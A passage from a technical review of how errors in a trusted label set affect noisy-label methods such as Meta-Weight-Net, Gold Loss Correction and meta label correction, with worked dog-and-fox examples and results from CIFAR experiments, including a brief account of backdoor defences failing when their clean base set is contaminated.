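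Noise also weakens the signal. In the convergence bound, the number of steps needed for a given precision grows with 1/(1 − η)², where η is the noise rate. This factor alone multiplies the number of steps by 2.8 at 40% noise and by 6.25 at 60%. The bound describes the worst case, so actual training may slow down much less.

The proof assumes that the label noise is drawn afresh for every batch. But a zoologist labels each photograph only once, so a mistake stays in the trusted set throughout training. If the 50 mistakes happen to favour one class, every pass through the trusted set repeats the imbalance. Larger batches make the steps more alike, but removing an imbalance in the set as a whole takes more trusted labels.

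### Flip noise breaks the proof

Suppose 30% of the trusted foxes carry the label "dog" and none carry the label "cat". The expected absolute error for a fox is now:

0.7 × 2(1 − p_fox) + 0.3 × 2(1 − p_dog) = 2 − 1.4 p_fox − 0.6 p_dog

With correct labels, the loss would be 2 − 2 p_fox. The noisy loss falls when the model moves probability from "cat" to "dog", even though this doesn't bring the prediction closer to "fox". The bracket in the proof contained every label, so the pulls towards the wrong classes cancelled out. Here only the pull towards "dog" remains, so the meta-gradient points in a different direction.

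The absolute error still offers some protection, because its minimum stays at the right answer until the flipped labels become the majority. The expression above is lowest when p_fox is 100%, because 1.4 is greater than 0.6, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest at 70% fox and 30% dog. The flipped labels do distort the path to the minimum, except when there are only two classes, because "dog" then loses whatever probability "fox" gains.

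Ghosh and Lan observe that averaging over all the classes to which a class's labels might have flipped recovers the original direction. This doesn't help with a particular dataset, where the labels have already flipped to one class. If the zoologist mistakes young foxes for dogs, the fact that a colleague might have mistaken them for cats doesn't cancel the error. However, spreading the errors over more classes does make them more like uniform noise.

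Neither loss was consistently better in the experiments with flips. On CIFAR-10, the absolute error did worse than cross-entropy under flip2 noise, by 0.9 points at 20% and 2.5 points at 40%. With 30% of the labels flipped to a single class, the absolute error reached 88.69%, compared with 91.01% for correct trusted labels, and cross-entropy with noisy labels did slightly better than both. On CIFAR-100, the absolute error did better than cross-entropy under flip2 noise. Ghosh and Lan call the robustness of both versions to flips an open problem.

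### Good accuracy from badly ordered weights

In some of the experiments, the AUC (the chance that a correct pool label outweighs a wrong one) had little to do with accuracy:

| Dataset and noise | Trusted labels | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flip2 20% | Correct | 0.95 | 90.28% |
| CIFAR-10, flip2 20% | Noisy, cross-entropy | 0.25 | 90.67% |
| CIFAR-10, flip2 20% | Noisy, absolute error | 0.97 | 89.78% |
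| CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | Correct | 0.96 | 70.39% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | Noisy, cross-entropy | 0.96 | 62.95% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | Noisy, absolute error | 0.97 | 70.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the version with the worst weights had the best accuracy. Its highest AUC at any point in training was 0.25, which means that a wrong label got more weight than a correct one in three out of four comparisons. On CIFAR-100, two versions ordered the weights equally well but differed by more than seven points in accuracy.

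The reversed order probably comes from the shape of the curve. Wrong labels tend to have high losses, so a curve that rises with the loss ranks them first. Flipped labels in the trusted set could make the curve rise. With cross-entropy, the mislabelled trusted images have the largest gradients once the model has begun to recognise the true classes. Under flip2 noise, a mislabelled pool image of the same true class has a one in two chance of sharing their wrong label, so their gradients often agree with those of high-loss pool images. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the chance is only one in nine. The absolute error gives little influence to labels to which the model assigns low probability, which would explain why its curve kept the right order.

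It is harder to explain why accuracy didn't suffer. The reason may partly be that the AUC measures the order of the weights, not their size. Weights of 0.51 for the wrong labels and 0.50 for the correct ones would give a terrible AUC but have almost no effect on training. Ghosh and Lan report that most weights lay in a narrower range with the absolute error than with correct trusted labels and cross-entropy. They suggest that this is why the absolute error's excellent AUC did not lead to better accuracy. They do not report the range for noisy trusted labels with cross-entropy, so it is only a guess that the curve was nearly flat in that case.

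Even a steep curve might do limited harm. At 20% flip2 noise, 80% of the pool images in each class have the right label, and two wrong labels account for 10% each. If the model treats all images of a class alike, it will predict a wrong label only when that label's average weight is more than eight times the right label's.

Another possible explanation is that the trusted set gives the method little signal for separating right labels from wrong ones. The set has the same noise as the pool, so it is in effect a random sample of the pool. Cross-entropy on such a set is lowest when the model's predictions match the noisy label frequencies, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. A model trained on the pool with equal weights would learn the same frequencies, provided it did not memorise individual labels. The trusted set still discourages memorisation, because memorised mistakes in the pool don't help to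 predict the labels of other images.

If this is what happened, the trusted set mainly limited overfitting, which takes far less accurate labels than finding the wrong labels in the pool. The random weights that Ren and colleagues tested had a similar effect under uniform noise. Ghosh and Lan did not test random or constant weights with their own training schedule, so their results cannot show how much of the accuracy depended on the trusted labels.

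The same reasoning may explain the CIFAR-100 result. With 40% uniform noise, the loss on the noisy trusted set is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of about 60%. The method can produce such a model by ranking the wrong labels below the correct ones but still giving them substantial weight. The AUC would then be high, but the classifier would still learn from many wrong labels.

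### A trusted set of 100 images

Zeng and colleagues study **data poisoning**, in which an attacker tampers with training data. Many defences need a trusted set, which Zeng and colleagues call the base set. They tested what happens to five defences, including Meta-Weight-Net, when the base set is contaminated. The other four deal with backdoors, where the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and the model learns to output a class of the attacker's choice whenever the pattern appears.

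| Defence | Task | Bad examples in the base set | Result with clean base set | Result with contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack works 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack works 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
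| Meta-Weight-Net | Train on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% accuracy |

The Meta-Weight-Net experiment used CIFAR-10 as the pool, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Training without a defence gave 69.99% accuracy. A clean trusted set of 100 labels raised accuracy by 21.2 points, but making 20 of those labels wrong reduced the gain by 9.3 points, or about 44%. Accuracy was still almost 12 points higher than with no defence.

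The study's abstract reports that the performance of the five defences deteriorates dramatically when less than 1% of the points in the base set are poisoned. The table shows this for I-BAU at 0.8%, and for two other defences at exactly 1%, just above the stated range. It does not show this for Meta-Weight-Net, which Zeng and colleagues tested only at 0% and 20%. The study's evidence for a collapse below 1% therefore concerns backdoor defences.

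The backdoor tests are best kept separate from the Meta-Weight-Net test because their bad examples differ from ordinary labelling mistakes. They all contain the pattern that the defence is supposed to find or remove, so they mislead it in the same way. The 20 wrong labels in the Meta-Weight-Net test were random, and their effects partly cancelled out.

### Why the two studies disagree

The type and amount of noise cannot explain the gap. Elsewhere in their study, Zeng and colleagues describe random flipping as a change to a different class, so about 20% of their labels were wrong, in no fixed pattern. The closest experiment by Ghosh and Lan used 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, which made 36% of the labels wrong. Its error rate was almost twice as high, but it did only about a sixth as much damage.

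The size of the trusted set is the most likely explanation. Zeng and colleagues had 100 trusted images, or about ten per class if the classes were balanced, while Ghosh and Lan had 100 per class. Random errors average out less well in a small set. The chance imbalance, relative to the signal from the correct labels, shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it is about three times larger with 100 labels than with 1,000. If each class has ten images and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong at random, about one of the ten classes should have at least four wrong labels. At the same error rate, a class of 100 images would be extremely unlikely to have 40% of its labels wrong.

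A small trusted set works about as well as a larger one if its labels are correct. Meta-Weight-Net reached 91.18% accuracy with 100 clean images, about the same as Ghosh and Lan got with 1,000 clean images at 20% flip2 noise. The weighting curve has few parameters and evidently needs few examples. The only disadvantage of a smaller set would then be that it is less tolerant of label errors.

Batch size matters less than the size of the trusted set. Suppose both teams used trusted batches of 100 and had an error rate of 20%, so that each batch contained about 20 wrong labels. In a set of 100, the same 20 wrong labels would appear at every step, whereas in a set of 1,000, ten batches would contain 200 different mistakes, which would cancel out more completely. Smaller batches would make the individual steps noisier in both cases. Zeng and colleagues do not give a batch size for this test.

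Zeng and colleagues also give no training schedule for this experiment, which could matter. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* found that Meta-Weight-Net overfitted late in training even with 2,000 correct trusted labels. If wrong trusted labels make this overfitting start earlier, a long schedule would hurt a contaminated run more than a clean one. Ghosh and Lan cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its starting value by epoch 38 or 50, depending on the network, so the model changed little in the later epochs. This early cut may have protected their runs with mislabelled trusted sets. A long schedule can't fully explain the result of Zeng and colleagues unless their clean run somehow escaped the same overfitting, because that run's accuracy was still high.

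Chance may also have played a part. Ghosh and Lan averaged five runs, and their noisy cross-entropy results on CIFAR-10 had standard deviations below half a point. Zeng and colleagues report no spread for theirs. With only 20 wrong labels, the results could depend a good deal on which images are mislabelled, though a nine-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

### The baseline decides where breakdown begins

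Neither study found an error rate at which Meta-Weight-Net did worse than ordinary training, but they might have with a stronger baseline. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random wrong labels, Zeng and colleagues report 69.99% accuracy without a defence. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* reports 87.0% for ordinary training at the same noise rate, though with a different network and schedule. Against that baseline, Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net with a contaminated trusted set, at 81.84%, would be worse than ordinary training.

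The comparison is even less favourable within the newer paper, where all the trusted labels were correct:

| CIFAR-10 pool noise | Ordinary training | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random wrong class | 87.0% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 50% random wrong class | 78.2% | 74.5% | 85.6% |
| 40% flips between similar classes | 85.0% | 77.8% | 88.6% |

By the last epoch, Meta-Weight-Net had fallen below ordinary training in all three CIFAR-10 cases, although at its best epoch it was 3.6 to 7.4 points ahead. Based on the last-epoch results, its breakdown rate on CIFAR-10 would be zero, because it fails to improve on the uncorrected pool even with a perfect trusted set. This comparison may be unfair, since the paper doesn't specify which epoch the ordinary-training figures come from. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Weight-Net stayed ahead even at the last epoch.

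The rate of trusted-label errors at which reweighting breaks down therefore depends on the training schedule and on how the user picks the final model. Wrong trusted labels can also lead the user to pick a worse model.

### Separate error rates for the pool and the trusted set

In both studies, the gold error rate was either zero or the same as the pool noise rate. Comparing the two cases shows the total damage at a given level of pool noise, but not how the damage grows as the gold error rate rises. In practice, the gold error rate usually lies between these two values. The software may mislabel 30% of the wildlife photographs while the zoologist mislabels 5%, and neither study tested such a combination.

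Newer work also tends to link the error rates of the trusted set and the pool. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) proposes a label-correction method that uses no clean data and draws its validation set at random from the noisy training set, so the two have about the same error rate. The paper argues that a noisy validation set can still be used to estimate how well a model would do on clean data, and that the estimate becomes more accurate as the set grows. This supports the emphasis on size, but results from a random sample of the pool don't show what happens when a trusted set has fewer errors or different ones.

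A limited search for work published since 2024 found no reweighting experiment that varies the gold error rate separately from the pool noise rate. The search did not cover language models, so such experiments may exist for them.

One can roughly estimate the damage by assuming that it grows in proportion to the share of wrong trusted labels. At an ε of 5%, the result of Zeng and colleagues implies a loss of about 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 with 100 trusted images. The results of Ghosh and Lan for 40% uniform noise imply losses of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, with 1,000 trusted images and cross-entropy. The estimate is too high if a few scattered errors mostly cancel out, and too low if the first few errors do the most harm. All three figures are for random errors, but the zoologist's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

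A direct test would take little compute. One could fix the pool noise at 30% flips, give the trusted set error rates of 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and repeat each run with 100 and 1,000 trusted images. The test should include constant and random weights as baselines, on the same training schedule, to show how much the trusted set matters.

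## Transition matrices: how trusted-set errors distort the estimated noise

Under reweighting, a wrong trusted label can gain influence during training, because its gradient grows as the model learns the true classes. Transition-matrix correction mostly avoids this because it groups the trusted photographs by label and averages over each group once, before training the final model. One wrong label in a group of 100 therefore has 1% of the weight in its group's average. But if some of the trusted "dogs" are really foxes, the method uses an average over both dogs and foxes as if it were an average over dogs alone.

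### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their method Gold Loss Correction. A first classifier learns the weak labels, and its average predictions for the trusted photographs of each class fill the matrix. A second classifier then trains on the pool, and the method applies the matrix to its predictions before comparing them with the weak labels. The second classifier also trains on the trusted set, where the method compares its predictions directly with the zoologist's labels, without the matrix.

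The matrix is estimated from the first classifier's predictions for the trusted photographs, not from their weak labels. This is valid if knowing a photograph's true class doesn't help predict its weak label once we have the photograph itself. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever a photograph fully determines its true class. The estimate also depends on how good the first classifier is and how many trusted examples each class has.

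Wrong trusted labels enter twice. They distort the matrix, and the second classifier also learns them directly.

### The estimate becomes G times T

Write T for the true transition matrix. Assume that the zoologist's errors depend only on the class, so that the software treats the mislabelled foxes like any other foxes. (This fails if the trusted labels copy the software's mistakes.)

A second matrix, G, gives the true classes behind each trusted label. If 90% of the photographs that the zoologist labelled "dog" show dogs and 10% show foxes, the dog row of G is (0.9, 0.1). The average prediction for this group is then 90% of the dog row of T plus 10% of its fox row. The same holds for every other label, so:

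estimated matrix = G × T

With correct trusted labels, G is the identity matrix and the estimate is T.

To see what this does to the final classifier, write p for the true class probabilities of a photograph and q for the classifier's prediction. The weak labels follow the probabilities Tᵀp. The classifier's prediction for them is (GT)ᵀq, which equals TᵀGᵀq. If T has an inverse, the two match when Gᵀq = p, so:

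q = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ p

T has dropped out of the formula. With enough data, the distortion depends only on the zoologist's errors, however noisy the software's labels are.

Hendrycks and colleagues assume the trusted labels are correct and do not derive this result. The closest published result is in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), which covers methods that don't use trusted labels. Those methods search the pool for **anchor points**, examples that almost certainly belong to one class. If the chosen examples are not true anchor points, the estimate is again the true matrix multiplied by a second matrix.

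### Two patterns of error

Suppose the survey contains only dogs and foxes, and the software labels 80% of the dogs and 60% of the foxes correctly. The table compares a correct trusted set with two faulty ones. In the first faulty set, 10% of the "dog" labels and 10% of the "fox" labels are wrong. In the second, 20% of the animals labeled "dog" are foxes, and all the "fox" labels are correct.

| | Correct labels | 10% of each label wrong | 20% of "dog" labels wrong |
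|---|---|---|---|
| Dog row (dog, fox) | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.28 |
| Fox row (dog, fox) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Determinant | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Prediction when the true dog probability is 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| True dog probability at which the decision changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The determinant, which measures how different the two rows are, falls by the same amount in both faulty cases, and the entries of the matrix change by the same total. But the symmetric errors only make the classifier overconfident, raising a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 without changing any decisions. The one-sided errors move the decision boundary, so the classifier labels a photograph "dog" even when it is 55% likely to show a fox.

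In the general two-class case, let a be the share of "dog" labels that are wrong and b the share of "fox" labels that are wrong. The classifier's dog probability is (p − b) / (1 − a − b), where p is the true dog probability. Its decision changes at p = (1 − a + b) / 2, which depends only on the difference between a and b.

Photographs that clearly show one animal are still classified correctly with either kind of error. If a photograph is certainly of a dog, the formula gives 1.125 with symmetric errors and 1.25 with one-sided errors, but a classifier cannot output more than 1, so it outputs 1. The errors cause mistakes only on ambiguous photographs. Suppose 50,000 of the million photographs have a true dog probability spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50. The one-sided errors change the decision for all of them, which raises the share the classifier gets wrong from about 45% to about 55%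 and adds 5,000 mistakes.

Even if the gold error rate is the same for every class, the errors can be one-sided in G. If a trusted set has 900 dogs and 100 foxes, and the zoologist mislabels 10% of each, the "fox" group contains 90 foxes and 90 dogs. Half of its labels are wrong, compared with about 1% in the "dog" group. The boundary moves to a dog probability of 0.74, so the classifier labels a photograph "fox" once the probability of a fox reaches 26%. The row for a rare class can therefore be badly distorted.

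Small groups have a similar problem. With ten trusted photographs per class and an ε of 5%, about 40% of the classes contain at least one wrong label. For each of those classes, at least a tenth of the photographs used to estimate the row belong to another class.

### When the rows become alike

As ε rises, the rows of the estimated matrix move closer together. The next table shows this for symmetric errors and the same software. The last column gives the classifier's average extra loss on the pool if it classifies a clear dog as a fox. This extra loss trains it to tell dogs from foxes.

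| ε | "Dog" entry, dog row | "Dog" entry, fox row | Determinant | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

At 50%, G is singular (it has no inverse). Its two rows are identical, so the classifier makes the same prediction for the weak label whichever animal it chooses, and it can no longer learn the difference between the animals from the pool. Above 50%, the rows swap places and the classifier learns to label dogs as foxes.

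A small trusted set can reach this point by chance. If ε is 40% and each class has ten trusted labels, there is a 13% chance that more than half of the 20 labels are wrong, which swaps the rows. If ε is 20%, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

With more classes, G can become singular at a much lower ε. Suppose a survey covers ten equally common species, and the zoologist labels eight of them correctly but cannot tell dogs from foxes, so half of the labels in each of those two groups are wrong. Only 10% of the trusted labels are wrong, but the dog and fox rows of G are identical, which makes G singular. The method still works for the other eight species. The overall gold error rate does not show how serious the problem is for dogs and foxes.

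Hou, Qin and colleagues (2020) test a correction method with a nearly singular matrix in *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data*. The method corrects the predictions of a trained classifier, and in theory it works for any matrix with a non-zero determinant. The test used handwritten digits and the true corruption rates rather than estimates. Half of the corrupted labels went to a single class.

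| Labels picked for corruption | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.5% | 96.1% |
| 70% | 12.9% | 93.3% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

At 90%, the matrix still had an inverse, but the correction was useless. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the overwhelming noise and the limited number of training images. This case is only roughly comparable to a faulty trusted set, because the weak labels themselves had lost most of their information. A faulty trusted set leaves that information in the weak labels but makes the method less able to use it.

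### Trusted labels as training targets

The second classifier trains on the trusted labels without any correction. From these labels alone, it would learn how often the zoologist uses each label. With 10% symmetric errors and equal numbers of dogs and foxes, a photograph with a true dog probability of 0.70 would get a prediction of 0.66. The distorted matrix raises the prediction for the same photograph to 0.75, so the two effects partly offset each other.

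One-sided errors in the trusted set bias the classifier in the same direction whether the set is used to estimate the matrix or to train the classifier directly. Suppose the trusted set has 500 dogs and 500 foxes, and the zoologist labels 125 of the foxes as dogs. Then 20% of the "dog" labels are wrong, as in the earlier example, and ε is 12.5%. The distorted matrix moves the boundary from 0.50 to 0.40, and training on the trusted labels alone would move it to 0.33. In both cases, the classifier predicts "dog" too often.

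The balance between the two routes depends on how often the classifier sees each set. The survey's trusted photographs make up only 0.1% of the data. On Clothing1M, however, Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the trusted images during training because this improved accuracy. Repetition also gives wrong labels in the trusted set more weight, and a large network may memorise them.

Leaving out direct training on the trusted labels would remove this route and seems likely to reduce accuracy only modestly. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute most of Gold Loss Correction's gains to the matrix, though they note that training on the trusted labels helps when the noise varies within a class. Direct training can do harm even when the trusted labels are correct. When they added it to Forward, a method that estimates the matrix without trusted labels, the average error on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and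 5% of the data trusted rose from 9.1% to 27.8%. They suspect that the estimated matrix and the clean labels gave conflicting training signals. Gold Loss Correction did not have this problem, but wrong trusted labels might cause it by distorting the matrix.

### What a wrong matrix costs

Hendrycks and colleagues put no errors into their trusted sets, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tested Gold Loss Correction or its successors with such errors. The trusted-set error rate at which the method breaks down may therefore never have been measured. Other experiments show what happens when the matrix is wrong for a different reason.

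When the trusted labels are correct, the estimated transition matrix is good. On CIFAR-100 with flip noise and 5% of the data trusted, replacing it with the true matrix lowered the average error by only 0.96 percentage points.

A cruder estimate costs much more. Hendrycks and colleagues also filled the matrix by counting the first classifier's top guesses on the trusted set, instead of averaging its probabilities. Counting hides much of the noise. If the software labels 60% of foxes correctly, "fox" is the top guess for nearly every clear fox, so the fox row shows almost no errors. The rest of the method stayed the same. The figures are test errors, averaged over pool noise from 0% to 100% and over several sizes of trusted set:

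| Dataset | No correction | Counted matrix | Averaged matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.6% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Twitter, parts of speech | 41.5% | 24.6% | 18.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 35.0% | 22.5% | 22.0% |

The biased matrix doubled the error on CIFAR-10 but had little effect on IMDB, which has only two classes. On every dataset, using it was still far better than no correction.

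*Dual T* (2020), which proposes a more accurate estimator without trusted labels, compares the same training methods with two different matrices. For one of these methods, Forward, the accuracies were:

| Dataset and pool noise | Ordinary training | Standard matrix | Dual-T matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 55.9% | 65.3% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% flips | 46.5% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
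| Fashion-MNIST, 45% flips | 73.9% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| Clothing1M, real noise | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

Neither matrix helped much on the real shop data, possibly because real errors depend on the individual image, which a single matrix cannot represent.

The size of the error in the matrix is a poor guide to the damage it does. Papers often measure this error by adding up the absolute errors of all entries and dividing by the sum of the true entries. By this measure, both faulty matrices in the dog and fox example are off by 8%, but only one changes any decisions. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* gives a five-class example in which an error of 2% changes the predicted class. The top two classes were nearly tied in that example, with original probabilities of 30% and 28%.

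The G-times-T formula limits this kind of error. If a share s of the labels in a trusted group is wrong, the absolute errors in its row add up to at most 2s. An average of 5% wrong labels per group can therefore add at most 10% to the matrix's error, beyond what a correct trusted set would leave. Without trusted labels, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, report errors of about 25% for their own estimator and 75% for older ones on CIFAR-100 with 45% of labels flipped. A trusted set with a few errors may thus give a better matrix than no trusted set, at least when the pool is very noisy.

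The rate of trusted-label errors at which the method breaks down also depends on how much it helps when those labels are correct. On CIFAR-10 with flips and 5% of the data trusted, Gold Loss Correction cut the average error from 53.3% to 6.6%, a large gain for trusted-label errors to undo. In another test, the weak labels came from a poor classifier and only 40% were right. With 1% of the data trusted, the method lowered the error from 28.3% to 26.9%, a gain that a few wrong trusted labels could erase. On house-number images with uniform noise and 1% trusted data, the average error was 28.1% with the correction and 25.5% without it. The breakdown rate there was zero, since the method raised the error even with correct trusted labels.

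### Matrices learned from the trusted loss

The matrix can also be learned using the meta-gradient. In *Training Noise-Robust Deep Neural Networks via Meta-Learning*, Wang, Hu and Hu start with a random matrix and adjust it throughout training. At each step, a trial model trains on a batch of pool examples with the current matrix. The method then changes the matrix in the direction that lowers the trial model's loss on the trusted set, sets negative entries to zero and rescales the rest. The real model then trains on the same batch with the new matrix.

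Wang and colleagues assume a clean trusted set. On CIFAR-10 with 30% noise, their method beat Gold Loss Correction at every size of trusted set they tried, especially at 50 images. Beyond 100 images, more trusted data helped little. As with Meta-Weight-Net, a small clean set was enough, but this does not imply that a small set containing label errors would be.

Wrong trusted labels should distort this matrix in the opposite direction from Gold Loss Correction. The trusted loss is lowest when the model reproduces the zoologist's label frequencies, including the mistakes. With 10% symmetric errors and equal classes, the matrix that does this has rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.65). Its determinant is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the true matrix, so the method underestimates the software's noise. A dog probability of 0.70 becomes 0.66, whereas Gold Loss Correction would make it 0.75, but both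 methods lead to the same decisions.

For the one-sided errors, with 125 of 500 trusted foxes labelled as dogs, learning the matrix from the trusted loss moves the boundary to 0.33. This is a larger bias than with Gold Loss Correction's matrix, which moves the boundary to 0.40. These calculations assume that training reaches the lowest possible trusted loss, which it may not do in practice.

*Label Alchemy* (Ghiassi, 2024) brings together related methods developed by researchers at Delft. One of them, TrustNet, learns the noise pattern from a trusted tenth of the training data, which has both weak and expert-validated labels. It uses the pattern to infer a new label for each pool example, then trains on a weighted combination of the inferred label and the original weak one. The weights change from epoch to epoch with the model's confidence. Because the weak label keeps some influence, a distorted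 matrix might do less harm than in a method that relies fully on the matrix. But the weak label also brings back the software's errors.

### Estimators that need no trusted labels

If the trusted labels are doubtful, one alternative is to estimate the matrix from the pool alone. The difficulty is that many matrices fit the pool equally well. A model with the matrix GT and the predictions (Gᵀ)⁻¹p gives the same weak-label probabilities as one with T and p. Every estimator therefore needs an assumption to choose between them:

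| Estimator | How it finds the matrix | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Reads each row from the pool example with the highest (or nearly the highest) predicted probability for that label | These examples are anchor points |
| Dual T | Splits the matrix into two parts and estimates one of them by counting labels | Anchor points exist, and weak labels are easier to predict than their exact probabilities |
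| T-Revision | Starts from likely anchor points and adjusts the matrix during training | The first estimate is close enough for the pool to improve it |
| VolMinNet | Looks for the matrix with the smallest determinant that still fits the pool | The true class probabilities of the examples are sufficiently varied |

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* introduced T-Revision, and Li and colleagues introduced VolMinNet. VolMinNet needs the weakest assumption about the examples. With enough pool data, it provably recovers the true matrix even without anchor points. On CIFAR-100 with 45% of labels flipped, it reached 58.9% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the best other method tested.

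VolMinNet also assumes that each class's most common label is the correct one. Flip rates above 50% break this assumption, leaving nothing in the pool to show which class is which. A trusted set can supply that information even if some of its labels are wrong. The information made a large difference under flips in Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where 5% of the data was trusted. Under uniform noise, Forward had an average error of 9.1% without using the trusted labels, almost the same as Gold Loss Correction's 9.0%. Under flips at rates up to 100%, Forward's error was 38.6%, against 6.6% for Gold Loss Correction.

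The pool can also provide a check on the trusted set. In the dog and fox example, the true probability that the software writes "dog" is between 0.40 and 0.80 for every photograph. With 10% symmetric errors, the estimated matrix allows only 0.44 to 0.76. Clear dogs at 0.80 and clear foxes at 0.40 fall outside this range, which shows that the matrix is wrong. With the one-sided errors, the range is 0.40 to 0.72, so only the clear dogs fall outside it and the fault must be in the dog row. The check needs some photographs that clearly belong to one class. It also needs accurate predictions from the first classifier, because overconfident predictions would fall outside the range too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their networks were overconfident.

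T-Revision suggests a way to use both the trusted set and the pool. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* notes that a clean validation set could provide a better starting matrix. A trusted set with a few errors might do the same, and the pool might then correct some of the distortion. This would be worth testing by deliberately adding errors to the trusted set, especially one-sided errors, because these move the decision boundary.

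## Label correction: how wrong trusted labels are copied into the pool

A transition matrix describes the software's errors class by class, so it cannot treat young foxes differently from other foxes. Label correction works on individual photographs, so if the zoologist has labelled a young fox as a dog, the method can learn to label young foxes as dogs throughout the pool, including those that the software had labelled correctly.

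### Meta Label Correction

In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais train two networks together. The main model is the classifier that the user wants in the end. The correction network takes the weak label of a pool photograph, together with the main model's features for that photograph, and returns a probability for every class. Training repeats these steps:

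1. **Proposal.** The correction network proposes a new label for each photograph in a pool batch, such as 80% fox, 15% dog and 5% cat.
2. **Trial update.** The main model takes a training step towards the proposed labels. The algorithm records how this step depends on the correction network's parameters.
3. **Trusted loss.** The updated model classifies a batch of trusted photographs, and the algorithm computes its loss against the zoologist's labels.
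4. **Correction update.** The algorithm traces this loss back through the trial step and adjusts the correction network so that its labels would have produced a lower trusted loss.
5. **Main update.** The main model trains on the pool batch with the adjusted labels.

In the main experiments, the main model takes five training steps for each update of the correction network. The main model also trains directly on part of each trusted batch, with the zoologist's labels as targets.

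Correction helps most when the pool is very noisy. Averaged over two kinds of noise and ten noise levels, Zheng and colleagues' correction method reached 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for Gold Loss Correction and 65.1% for Meta-Weight-Net, which reweights examples instead of correcting their labels. They attribute Meta-Weight-Net's low accuracy to the high noise levels, where the given label is usually wrong and reweighting it recovers little.

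### What one trusted label does to a new label

Label correction uses the meta-gradient G much as reweighting does. If gᵢ(c) is the gradient of the loss on pool photograph i when its label is class c, then raising the probability of c in the new label lowers the trusted loss in proportion to G·gᵢ(c). Label correction computes this dot product for every class, whereas reweighting computes it only for the weak label.

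Zheng and colleagues do not work the expression out further, but for the last layer of the network it has a simple form. Leaving out a term that is the same for all classes, the pull towards class c is:

sum over trusted photographs of similarity × (1 if the trusted label is c, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability of c)

Each trusted photograph therefore casts a vote for its own label, reduced by what the model already predicts. Take the earlier example of a young fox with five equally similar trusted neighbours, one of them mislabelled as a dog:

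| Prediction for young foxes (cat, dog, fox) | Pull towards cat | Pull towards dog | Pull towards fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.67 | −0.67 | +2.33 |
| 0%, 20%, 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.50 |

If the model makes the same prediction for all young foxes, that prediction should settle at 20% dog and 80% fox, matching the trusted labels, so "fox" stays the most probable class. If three of the five labels were "dog", the prediction would settle at 60% dog.

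The weak label does not appear in this formula, so the pull towards "dog" is just as strong for a young fox that the software labelled "fox". However, the correction network receives the weak label as an input and can learn to keep it where that lowers the trusted loss. On CIFAR-10, the network has about 18,000 adjustable numbers, some 60 times as many as the curve in Meta-Weight-Net. This gives it room to treat photographs differently, so a mistake about young foxes can change their labels without affecting those of other animals.

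### Two later correctors

Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Purify Noisy Labels via Meta Soft Label Corrector*, give the trusted set a narrower job. Their corrector mixes three existing labels:

new label = α × weak label + (1 − α) × [β × previous new label + (1 − β) × current prediction]

Two small networks set α and β, and each takes a single loss value as input. Only these two networks learn from the trusted set. Trusted labels can therefore change the proportions of the mixture, but they cannot introduce a class that the weak label, the previous label and the main model's prediction all rule out. If the software and the main model both output "fox", the zoologist's mistake cannot change the label to "dog". This design should therefore tolerate wrong trusted labels better than Meta Label Correction does, but it relies more on a classifier trained on the pool.

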